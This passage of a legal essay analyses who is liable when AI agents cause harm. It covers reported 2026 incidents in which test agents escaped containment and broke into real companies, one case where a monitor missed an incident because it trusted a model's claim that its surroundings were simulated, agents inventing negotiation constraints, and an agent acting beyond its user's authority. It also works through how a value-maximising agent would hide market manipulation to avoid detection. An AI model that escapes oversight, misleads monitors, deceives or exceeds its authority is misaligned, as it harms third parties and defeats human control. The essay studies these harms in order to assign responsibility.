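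OpenAI's case is harder, because its agents had already got online once before the tests resumed in July. What the company knew also depends on which employees' knowledge counts. In 1987 a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what several employees of the Bank of New England knew about a customer's large cash withdrawals, which the bank had failed to report. A prosecutor could likewise combine what OpenAI's team saw in May with what its security staff learned in July. But that would show only that the company knew agents had used the internet without permission, not that it knew they were likely to attack another company. OpenAI had also investigated and fixed what it found rather than looking away, even if its investigation did not go far enough.

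If a second incident of this kind happened, the companies would have known much more beforehand. Anthropic has since built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution and tested its models on it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models in about 30%. If a company read those figures, strongly suspected that its next exercise was connected to the internet, and told its staff not to check, that would come close to wilful blindness. The prosecution would still have to show that the company intended the access, and it is unclear whether wilful blindness can substitute for intention as it can for knowledge.

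A company that checks the connection and gets it wrong a second time is more likely to be negligent, and may have to pay more, but it is not wilfully blind. In California a victim can claim punitive damages for "despicable" conduct in conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. But a company owes them only if an officer, director or managing agent was at fault in that way. This gives senior managers a reason to avoid hearing about warnings like those of May 2026, which is a good argument for requiring staff to pass them on.

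### Negligence and containment

In a negligence claim, the victims would not have to prove that the companies intended any access. The main disputes would be about foreseeability, the duty of care and what reasonable care required.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) addresses the defence that nobody could have predicted what an agent did. A developer will describe the accident in detail, since the exact chain of events was probably new, while the victim will describe it in general terms. Abungu wants American courts to use broad categories when they decide whether a developer owed a duty, so that it is enough that an autonomous agent might injure someone through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer had been careless and whether the harm was too remote.

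Abungu argues that agents are unpredictable because developers choose performance over systems that people can understand, so they should not benefit from that unpredictability. This is partly convincing, since OpenAI chose to set tasks that might be impossible and to run agents on them with very large amounts of computing power. But Anthropic looked in Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and could not find a single cause, so not everything about an agent's behaviour is somebody's choice.

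A court could probably find that the 2026 intrusions were foreseeable without relaxing the test. The companies had told their models to attack computers and had meant to keep them off the internet, presumably because somebody had foreseen what they might do to real systems. An ordinary deployer has a better argument that a break-in was unforeseeable, because Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The debt-collection firm, for example, only asked for addresses. But after so much publicity, it would struggle to persuade a court that nobody had thought an agent might break in.

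Duty is the greater obstacle, because many American courts do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as Hugging Face's costs of investigating the intrusion and securing its systems. Abungu's proposal is limited to personal injury, which the law has long taken more seriously than financial loss. The hacking statute also lets some victims sue, but only if the defendant has violated it, and it expressly excludes claims for the negligent design of software.

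If a court finds a duty, the claim that the companies were careless looks strong. American judges often compare the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. A defendant who omits the precaution is negligent if B < PL. The formula comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board.

Checking whether a test machine can reach the internet is a very small burden compared with the harm of a break-in at a real company. Anthropic accepts that careful checks of this kind and real-time log monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The burden was even smaller for OpenAI because it already had a monitoring system. OpenAI estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

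Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, which the monitor treated as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behaviour reliably. Reasonable containment therefore probably includes cutting the connection and testing that it is cut, as well as a monitor that does not depend on the model's account of what it is doing. It also requires somebody with the authority to stop the test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

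The companies would gain little by pointing out that several of them had made similar mistakes. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held the owners of two tugs liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court said that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

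Anthropic, Meta and Google could try to argue that Irregular is liable instead of them. In American law, someone who hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's negligence, but inherently dangerous work is an exception. Running a model that can hack, without its usual safeguards, might qualify. Each company could also be negligent itself for not checking what Irregular had built. Anthropic has written that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is a sensible way to run an investigation but does not settle who would have to pay damages.

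The improvements the companies have made since then should not count against them in court, because American rules of evidence generally prevent a claimant from using a later repair to prove earlier negligence. The rule is meant to keep defendants from being afraid to make repairs. A published account of what went wrong has less protection, so a company that investigates frankly, as OpenAI did, may be providing evidence for the people who sue it.

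### Lawsuits, inquiries and reporting rules

The first lawsuit came from a nonprofit rather than from Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint, which relies on California's computer crime statute. That statute covers a person who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes somebody or something else to access it. The complaint also cites a newer law that bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

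The words about causing access fit an AI agent well, but the nonprofit still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. This may be why it alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, as Law360 reports in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The warnings of May and July support part of that allegation, but OpenAI could have known that agents had escaped their restrictions without knowing that they were entering Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the nonprofit wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI calls the claim completely without merit.

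In November California sued OpenAI too. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The objection has some merit, since other companies' models also broke into real systems. But OpenAI's case differs because its agents broke out of their test environment and some of its staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

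Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has opened an investigation. In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable" and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for an exemption from liability and that he opposed it. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight but has announced plans for an AI task force.

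The European Commission could act sooner. In October its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations may open in December or January. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales without proving that anyone intended a break-in. It can ask whether the company properly assessed and reduced the risks of its models.

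Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An exercise that accidentally reaches real companies does not clearly fall into either category. If the exemption applies, the Act would restrict companies least when they run their models with the fewest safeguards.

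American state laws set high thresholds for reporting AI incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A cyberattack by a model acting on its own counts if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but is also aimed at very serious incidents.

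None of the 2026 intrusions is known to have come near those figures. California's Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI might have had to report its incident on that ground, while Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its cases. State data-breach laws don't solve the problem, because they mainly require the business that holds personal data to notify the people affected, and that business may not know about the intrusion. When Anthropic contacted the organisations that Claude had broken into, the first two it reached had not noticed.

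## Three statutes that assign responsibility in advance

Judges developed the rules on innocent agents, employees and elephants case by case, after somebody had been hurt, but a legislature can decide beforehand who will answer for a machine. California has barred companies from blaming their AI, the European Union has made software producers liable for defects, and the UK has moved responsibility for how a self-driving car drives from the person in the driving seat to a company. None of these laws would help the telephone company much in version C of the debt-collection case, where nobody at the firm expected the agent to break in.

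### California's Assembly Bill 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the privacy group EPIC. In a civil case, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In version C, this rule would apply to both the firm and the developer.

The barred argument adapts an ordinary rule of tort law, under which a careless defendant can sometimes escape liability because an independent event broke the chain of causation. For example, a builder who leaves a ladder out overnight will probably not have to pay if a stranger uses it to climb into a bedroom and commit murder. A company might argue that its AI's decision was also an independent event. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the final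 bill, calls the measure "largely preemptive" because no court had yet ruled on that argument. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) found no defendant who had won with it, and mentions Air Canada as one that tried.

The Act removes this defence without creating any liability. In the Assembly's example, a company skips safety tests on its navigation software, and a self-driving car that uses the software speeds up at an unmarked road closure and severely injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian still has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it tested the software carelessly and that this caused the injury. The company cannot argue that the AI decided to accelerate, but it can argue that the car's manufacturer should have fitted a manual override, which would reduce what the company has to pay.

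TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, objected that the bill would in effect impose strict liability by ruling out arguments about foreseeability and user error. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rejected this objection in *Artificial intelligence* (2025) because the bill did not change the basis for liability. The legislature still added a clause in September 2025 that expressly preserves other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity".

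In version C, the firm could therefore argue that proper supervision would not have stopped the break-in, or that no reasonable company would have expected an agent looking for addresses to use a password it happened to find. It could blame the telephone company for leaving the password where the agent could get it, or the developer for ignoring bad test results. But it could not assign a share of the blame to the agent, which is legally neither a person nor an entity.

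The argument the bill bars is close to one it permits. The Assembly's analysis says the bill is meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, but the final text lets them present evidence on foreseeability. The text should prevail, so the firm may argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. It may not argue that the break-in was the agent's own doing and therefore not the firm's responsibility, though a competent lawyer will usually be able to recast that argument as the permitted one.

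The telephone company must also show that the firm owed it a duty of care. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, since their losses were purely financial. The firm might win on that ground without mentioning its agent's autonomy. The Act also doesn't prove anyone's state of mind, so the nonprofit suing OpenAI can't use it to show that the company acted knowingly.

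The Act removes one bad incentive, since a firm cannot improve its excuse by giving its agent more freedom. But it doesn't require anyone to keep logs or restrict access. The law firm Baker McKenzie concludes that companies along the supply chain should document who is responsible for what, since they can still blame one another.

### The EU's directive on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. It covers products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

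A manufacturer is strictly liable, but only if the product has a defect, meaning it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Listing every conceivable side effect in a warning does not make an unsafe product safe. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The maker of Matthias's learning lift could no longer plead that the lift had changed its own parameters since delivery. The directive does not cover lost business, however, so the executive stranded on the 34th floor would still get no compensation.

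The victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the victim has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court presumes the same if the product lacks a logging function that the law requires, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove the defect or the causal link, the victim only has to show that it is likely. A person suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

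A developer has a defence if the defect arose after the product left its control, but it keeps control for as long as it can update the software. It can also avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. After the intrusions of 2026, a developer would have trouble proving this about an agent's tendency to use other people's passwords. States may depart from this second defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, since updated) reports that Finland's draft law leaves it out, while Germany and most of the other states that had published bills by August 2026 keep it.

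The directive does not apply in Britain, so suppose that version C happens in Germany. The telephone company has no claim, because only natural persons can claim compensation. Its customers are natural persons, but the agent only copied their addresses. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even in part. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not count by themselves, though the customers might have a claim under data protection law.

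If the agent had instead wiped a customer's family photographs from the telephone company's storage service, the customer could claim the cost of recovering them. The claim would be against the developer, because the debt-collection firm only used the agent.

### Why the directive reaches makers

Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, explains the case for making developers liable. They choose the training data and safeguards, they are best placed to find and correct a fault, and they can spread the cost over all their customers through the price. He would still hold users liable in negligence if they understood the risk, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic tool despite knowing its error rate. The directive leaves such claims to national law.

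This division suits a defective kettle better than an AI agent, because an agent's safety depends much more on the choices of whoever puts it to work. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume that a proven fault had caused the harm, but withdrew it in February 2025, according to Lexis+'s *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the EU Product Liability Directive)*.

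A deployer can still count as a manufacturer. The definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so it covers a firm that builds its own agent. It also includes anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. The modification must change the product's purpose, type or performance in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and it must make the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. Retraining an office assistant to test other companies' security would probably qualify, but giving it one more password probably would not, even if the password leads to the break-in. Deployers therefore have a reason to use an agent as its developer intended, but little reason to monitor it.

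The developer, on the other hand, has a reason to care how its customers behave. If a defective agent causes harm, the victim can recover the full amount from the developer even if someone else contributed to the harm. This applies when an outsider exploits a weakness, as in version D, and apparently also when a firm deploys the agent carelessly. The developer may be able to recover some of the money from the firm under national law or their contract. It could also insist that its customers limit what the agent can access, and build the product so that they have to.

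### Which states have transposed it

A directive takes effect through national legislation. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished passing the laws needed, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other states had prepared drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Germany followed in the autumn. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a Bundestag vote for 8 October, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported the same week that the bill had passed. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, points out that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. The directive binds states, not companies, so a person injured by software in a country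 that misses the deadline cannot sue the manufacturer directly under the new rules. Courts there will have to interpret the old law, as far as its wording allows, in line with the directive.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to accept responsibility before a car may drive itself. The government authorises a type of vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This company must be of good repute and financially sound, and must make sure the vehicle continues to meet that standard.

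The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, he is not guilty of any offence that arises from the way it drives, such as speeding or going through a red light. He still has to be fit to drive, and he remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. He also has to take over when the car signals that he must, and he loses the protection if he fails to do so in the time allowed.

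A car cannot commit an offence, so the Act uses the term "traffic infraction" for anything the car does that would be an offence if a person were driving. The government can respond by fining the company, ordering it to prevent a repetition or put things right for those affected, or suspending or withdrawing the authorisation. Withholding safety information from the government, or giving it false information, is a crime, and a more serious one if the concealed danger kills or badly hurts somebody. This addresses a weakness of the rules on dogs and horses, under which a developer may be better off keeping its test reports vague.

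A 2018 Act requires the car's insurer to pay for injuries and most property damage, so an injured person does not have to work out whether the software, the manufacturer or the user was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. It may refuse to cover an owner who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update, which gives owners a reason to keep the software updated.

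The Act covers only vehicles, so it does not apply to version C. If Parliament passed a similar law for AI agents, giving the manager immunity would make little difference. Drivers need immunity because the prosecution can usually prove speeding without showing a guilty mind, but the manager in version C is already safe from prosecution for lack of mens rea. The concept of an infraction would be more useful, because a regulator could treat the agent's use of the password as one on the ground that it would be an offence if a person did it. But whether it would be an offence depends on what that person knew about the access, which rarely matters for speeding. The regulator would have to assume a person who knew everything in the agent's records.

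Under this model the developer would probably be the authorised company. The nearest equivalent to a deployer is the licensed operator, which the Act requires for vehicles that travel with nobody on board able to take over. The operator is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during a journey. A debt-collection firm that lets its agent run all night is in a similar position, and a duty like the operator's would apply to it before anything went wrong. This scheme would be harder to run for agents, because a car has one task and a detailed code of traffic law to follow, whereas an office agent may have a new task every hour.

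The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. As of June 2025, the government planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027 and to pilot driverless taxis and bus-like services from spring 2026. On that timetable, drivers cannot yet rely on the immunity.

### Bills in the US Congress

Democratic Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in 2026. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the bill would require an agent that serves consumers to keep records of what it does and to have its user's documented permission, which must be limited in scope and which the user can withdraw at any time. These requirements are also sensible for the agent in version C, but the bill would probably not cover that agent because it works for a business.

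Two bills from 2025 deal with liability directly. The AI LEAD Act, from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defects and inadequate warnings. Like the EU directive, it would make deployers liable mainly when they had substantially changed the system, though it would also cover deliberate misuse. The RISE Act, from the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from claims over mistakes their AI makes when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use it for clients. In return, developers would have to publish technical details, including known failures. The protection would leave more of the responsibility with the professional who chose to rely on the AI.

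Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. Durbin and Lummis did not stand for re-election, so other senators would have to lead on their bills. Any new law would need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

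## What the cases share and where AI agents differ

In most of the cases so far, the intermediary was not to blame or the victim could not usefully sue it, and the court looked to someone behind it to answer for the harm.

| Case | Intermediary | Who was liable | What the other side had to prove about them | Could the intermediary be liable too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R v Michael* (1840) | Boy of five | The baby's mother | Intention to kill | No |
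| Cat King case (1988) | Deluded policeman | The two people who deceived him | Intention to kill, and control over him | Yes, and he was |
| *Morris* (1991) | Computer worm | Its author | Intention to enter computers without authorisation | No |
| JR Tokai (2016) | Man with dementia | Nobody | That they were his supervisors | No |
| *Bertrand* (1997) | Boy of 12 on a bicycle | His father | Parental responsibility, not fault | Yes |
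| *Broom v Morgan* (1953) | Husband running a beer house | His employer | That it employed him | Not to his wife |
| *Behrens* (1957) | Elephants | The circus | That it kept them | No |
| *Moffatt* (2024) | Chatbot | Air Canada | Carelessness | No |

The people and companies who had to pay or go to prison had used the intermediary, controlled it, supervised it or profited from its work. The criminal cases also required a guilty intention, but a civil court could sometimes hold a defendant liable solely because of their relationship to the intermediary.

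An AI agent fits easily into the second column, with the worm and the chatbot. But it differs from the boy who found the laudanum in several ways, some much more important than others.

### The agent may form the plan itself

Catherine Michael had decided to kill her baby before the boy touched the bottle. When an AI agent causes harm, there may be no one who decided on it beforehand. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a coding agent whose contribution to a software project was rejected in February 2026. The agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on the project's maintainer. Its operator had given it few instructions and did not read the post before it was published.

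*'Hard AI Crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) discusses cases in which an AI system does what would be an intentional crime if a person did it, but no human has the necessary mens rea. Its example is spoofing, which means placing large orders on a financial market with the intention of cancelling them. Navinder Sarao spoofed American markets in 2010 using a program that followed his strategy, and the authorities could trace the orders to him. A newer trading agent, instructed only to maximise profit, might learn to spoof without anyone intending it to.

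Gervais and Nay found a mild version of this in an experiment. They had two AI agents negotiate a software licence a hundred times without a script. One agent was to keep the cost down and the other to maximise revenue. Every negotiation ended in agreement, but the agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. People bluff like this too, often lawfully, so the experiment shows agents choosing deceptive means but not committing crimes.

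Gervais and Nay would look for the guilty mind earlier, in the decision to deploy the agent. A company that knows its agents pursue goals persistently, and still deploys them in finance or healthcare without proper safeguards, may be reckless even if nobody foresaw the particular harm. They also suggest endangerment offences, which punish people for creating an unjustifiable risk whether or not anyone is hurt. A new endangerment offence could cover some careless deployers whom existing hacking offences do not.

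Innocent agency therefore fails in version C, in which nobody at the firm expected the break-in. It can fail for the same reason with a human agent. If the five-year-old had thought of poisoning the baby by himself, there would have been nobody to convict. But people normally use AI agents by giving them a goal to achieve by whatever means they can find, and few people do that with small children. The civil rules work better here, since the circus had to pay even though nobody there wanted a stampede.

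### The agent may represent the facts and the rule

The boy did not know what was in the bottle, and the airline in *White v Ridley* did not know about the drugs. An AI agent, however, may record in its log that a password belongs to somebody else, and its training data may well include the Computer Misuse Act. Whether such an agent is still innocent is therefore open to question.

Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent was never simply a report of what went on in somebody's head. Courts infer it from conduct and attribute it even to companies. An American court once enforced the sale of a farm although the seller insisted that he had been joking. On this view, a court need not decide whether an AI agent really intends anything. It can ask whether treating the agent's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of a particular rule, so the answer may be yes in tort and no in criminal law.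 They propose five factors:

- how far the agent chose its own means
- whether it kept to its goal in the face of obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is

To test persistence, researchers asked an agent to build a web server with a login system and kept sabotaging the work with missing software, refused permissions and corrupted files. In fifty trials, the agent never switched to an easier goal and rarely just repeated a failed command. It succeeded most often when it faced all these problems at once, because it then abandoned the failing tools and tried a different approach, such as another programming language.

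Gervais and Nay acknowledge that these were controlled tests of a few abilities. An AI coding agent, Claude Code, also built and ran both experiments and did the first evaluation of the results, with little human guidance. A bigger problem for the question of innocence is that all the obstacles in the server experiment were technical, so it does not show what an agent does when the only way forward is forbidden. The five factors also serve different purposes. If nobody can explain why an agent did something, that may be a good reason to make the victim's case easier to prove, but it is not evidence that the agent did it on purpose.

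Mukherjee and Chang call AI the "quintessential" innocent agent. Their method, "operational agency", uses an AI system's goals, predictions and safeguards as evidence of people's intent, foresight and care. To assess the system's goals, a court would look at what the developer rewarded it for during training. Rewarding it for getting around copyright protection would suggest the developer intended to infringe, while rewarding it for keeping users engaged regardless of the consequences would suggest recklessness or negligence if harm followed. To assess safeguards, the court would ask whether a safer design was feasible and whether the developer had let testers attack the system before release.

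The test for foresight is the weakest. Mukherjee and Chang would treat a developer as knowing the risks that appear in the system's training data. A large language model's training data covers almost every danger people have written down, so they would treat its developer as having foreseen nearly everything. Warnings in the system's logs are better evidence, but a developer can avoid creating it by building a system that logs fewer warnings. And if the behaviour was unforeseeable and the safeguards were sound, nobody is at fault under their approach, and the telephone company is left with its loss.

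AI agents still fall within the doctrine of innocent agency despite these differences. English law treats a nine-year-old as innocent however well he understands that stealing is wrong. Nerantzi and Sartor similarly compare AI agents to infants and people with mental disorders, who may act intentionally but cannot respond to moral reasons in the way criminal responsibility requires. An AI agent that represents the rule it is breaking is in the same legal position as one that does not, so its notes matter only as evidence against the people who read them.

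### Several people may shape one act

In the debt-collection case, the developer may have trained the agent to keep trying when it gets stuck, the firm left a stray password where the agent could find it, and the manager wanted the addresses by Friday. In version D, an outsider also planted the instruction that prompted the agent to act.

Yao sorts such cases by how the human and the agent planned the work. If a person controls every step, the AI is an ordinary tool. If the person sets the goal and the agent works out the steps, they are planning together, and the court should ask which steps the person authorised. Sebastian Heyneman, for example, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him,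 and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. His instructions covered writing to people at the forum but not agreeing to a sponsorship.

Yao calls the remaining category "autonomous drift", in which the agent changes its intermediate goals without checking with anyone. The comparison is with an employee who goes on a "frolic" of his own, for which the employer is not liable. Applying that rule to AI agents would be too generous to deployers, because an AI agent has no business of its own to pursue, as a driver does when he borrows the firm's van to move a friend's sofa. The agent in version C broke in to get the addresses the firm had asked for. Yao's suggestion that courts use the record of the interaction to find where the agent left its task is more useful, if such a record was kept.

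Mukherjee and Chang divide liability by comparing what each party did. If the developer built robust safeguards and a user deliberately got around them, the user bears most of the liability. If the safeguards were weak and an innocent request triggered the harm, the developer does. If both were careless, they share it. These examples omit the deployer, although a firm that leaves passwords unsecured may have contributed more to the harm than either the developer or the user.

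Civil courts routinely divide losses like this, so in tort the number of people involved changes only who pays and how much. In criminal law the number makes no difference if one person has the whole guilty mind, as the manager does in version A and the outsider does in version D, but it matters when each person knows only a part. The developer knows that the model misuses passwords, an engineer at the firm knows that the model can reach this password, and the manager knows neither. An American court may add together what the employees of one company know, but the developer and the firm are separate companies, so there may be no person or company that knows enough to be guilty.

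### Punishing the agent

An employee who thinks of using a stolen password has his own reasons not to, since he could lose his job or go to prison. An AI agent has nothing comparable to lose. A firm that replaces a clerk with an agent therefore loses a safeguard it never had to pay for.

Nerantzi and Sartor propose building a substitute into the agent. They imagine an agent that gives every possible action a value and picks the action with the highest. In their example, manipulating the market is worth 10 units and honest trading is worth 2. Manipulation has a 20% chance of being detected, in which case the agent's user would lose 2 units of reputation. Manipulation is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 units on average, so the agent manipulates the market. If the law adds a sanction of 100 units for detected manipulation, the average becomes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (8 − 100) = −10.4, and the agent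 trades honestly. The sanction works because it lowers the value the agent calculates for manipulation, so the agent does not need money, fear or a conscience.

With these figures, any sanction above 38 units would be enough to deter manipulation. But if the agent could get the chance of detection below about 8%, manipulation would again be the better option despite the sanction of 100, so an agent of this kind would have a reason to hide the manipulation.

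Nerantzi and Sartor wrote in 2024 that agents of this type were still rare. Today's office agents mostly run on language models, which have no table of gains and penalties for a deployer to edit. The deployer can mention a penalty in the instructions but cannot be sure it will have any effect. Nerantzi and Sartor also describe an agent with a separate module that rules out illegal actions however large the gain, which is closer to what a deployer can do now by blocking a connection. They would require deployers to use one of these two methods where the technology exists, but they leave open whether a deployer who fails to do so should be criminally liable.

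A research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law compares AI agents to children, who may act intentionally without being fit for punishment, but notes that people can change an AI agent's decision-making in advance. It argues that only humans can be punished, either for leaving out a mechanism to do so or for delegating carelessly.

Nobody punished the boy in *Michael*, so the analogy with innocent agents still holds even though an AI agent cannot be punished. The comparison with employees is weaker, because the threat of prosecution or dismissal can restrain an employee but not an AI agent. Penalties therefore have to fall on the people who can restrain the agent.

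### Should an AI agent be a legal person?

If an agent were a legal person, its victims could sue it. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not adopt the idea. Mukherjee and Chang describe another proposal, which would treat an advanced AI system like a limited company. The system would have to carry insurance, and its creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. This would at least help the telephone company in version C, which could claim against an insurer even if nobody was careless.

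The usual objection to making an AI agent a legal person is that the agent would own only what its makers gave it, and they could blame it whenever something went wrong. Gervais and Nay add that an AI system can reappear as a "different" person. These objections are more convincing than the case for personhood, mainly because insurance does not require personhood. A legislature could make deployers insure their agents, much as the UK relies on car insurance to pay for accidents with self-driving cars.

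Idaho ruled out personhood for AI systems in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The article calls such laws premature and too categorical because research on AI cognition continues. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, introduced in 2025, would deny AI systems personhood and declare them nonsentient. Its sponsor wants to stop people from blaming the AI for what they do with it, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025).

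A ban on personhood does less for victims than that aim suggests. It prevents a firm from naming its agent as the defendant, but the firm in version C can still argue that it took reasonable care. The ban also doesn't stop a firm from using a separate company to avoid liability. Gervais and Nay point out that in several states an AI system can already run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If that company has no money, the victim is hardly better off than if the agent were a legal person. A legislature can deal with liability without deciding whether AI could ever be conscious.

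### Many copies at once

Michael's plan depended on one bottle, and only one child found it. A popular AI agent may be running in thousands of firms, and every copy may have the same fault. If the agent misuses a password once in 100,000 tasks, a firm that gives it a hundred tasks a day would wait almost three years, on average, for a break-in. Ten thousand such firms would have about ten break-ins a day. A faulty update, or a hidden instruction on a widely read web page, could also cause many break-ins in the same hour.

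Each firm sees only its own break-in, which looks like a freak accident, but the developer may see the pattern and can often repair every copy at once. This is a good reason to put more of the liability on the developer. Deployers are still answerable, and they have less of an excuse once the first failures become public. Insurance is also harder, because an insurer that can easily pay for scattered accidents may not survive thousands of claims from a single fault. The analogy with innocent agents still holds, though, because each break-in is one agent's act with particular people behind it.

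The comparison with innocent agents fails when the harm comes from many AI agents together. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, warns that agents that learn from and adapt to one another can produce fraud or manipulation that nobody programmed. Pricing is the clearest example. Mukherjee and Chang cite an experiment in which pricing algorithms learned to charge above competitive prices without communicating with each other. They also discuss RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords using private data from all of them. A federal court held that delegating pricing to shared software like this could plausibly amount to an unlawful agreement, and in November 2025 another order preliminarily approved settlements in which 27 landlords would pay $141.8 million.

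The landlords had at least chosen to share their data with the same company. If separate agents arrive at high prices with no agreement between their deployers, innocent agency does not apply, because it holds the person behind an act responsible only if the act would have been a crime had he done it himself, and a landlord who raises his own rent commits no crime.

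## Which rule makes deployers oversee their agents: a worked comparison

A firm that cares only about money will supervise its AI agent if supervision costs less than the damages it expects to avoid. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, built a mathematical model on this idea to compare liability rules. He measured the benefits people get from an activity, minus accident losses and the cost of preventing accidents. The best rule maximizes that total when everyone follows their own interests.

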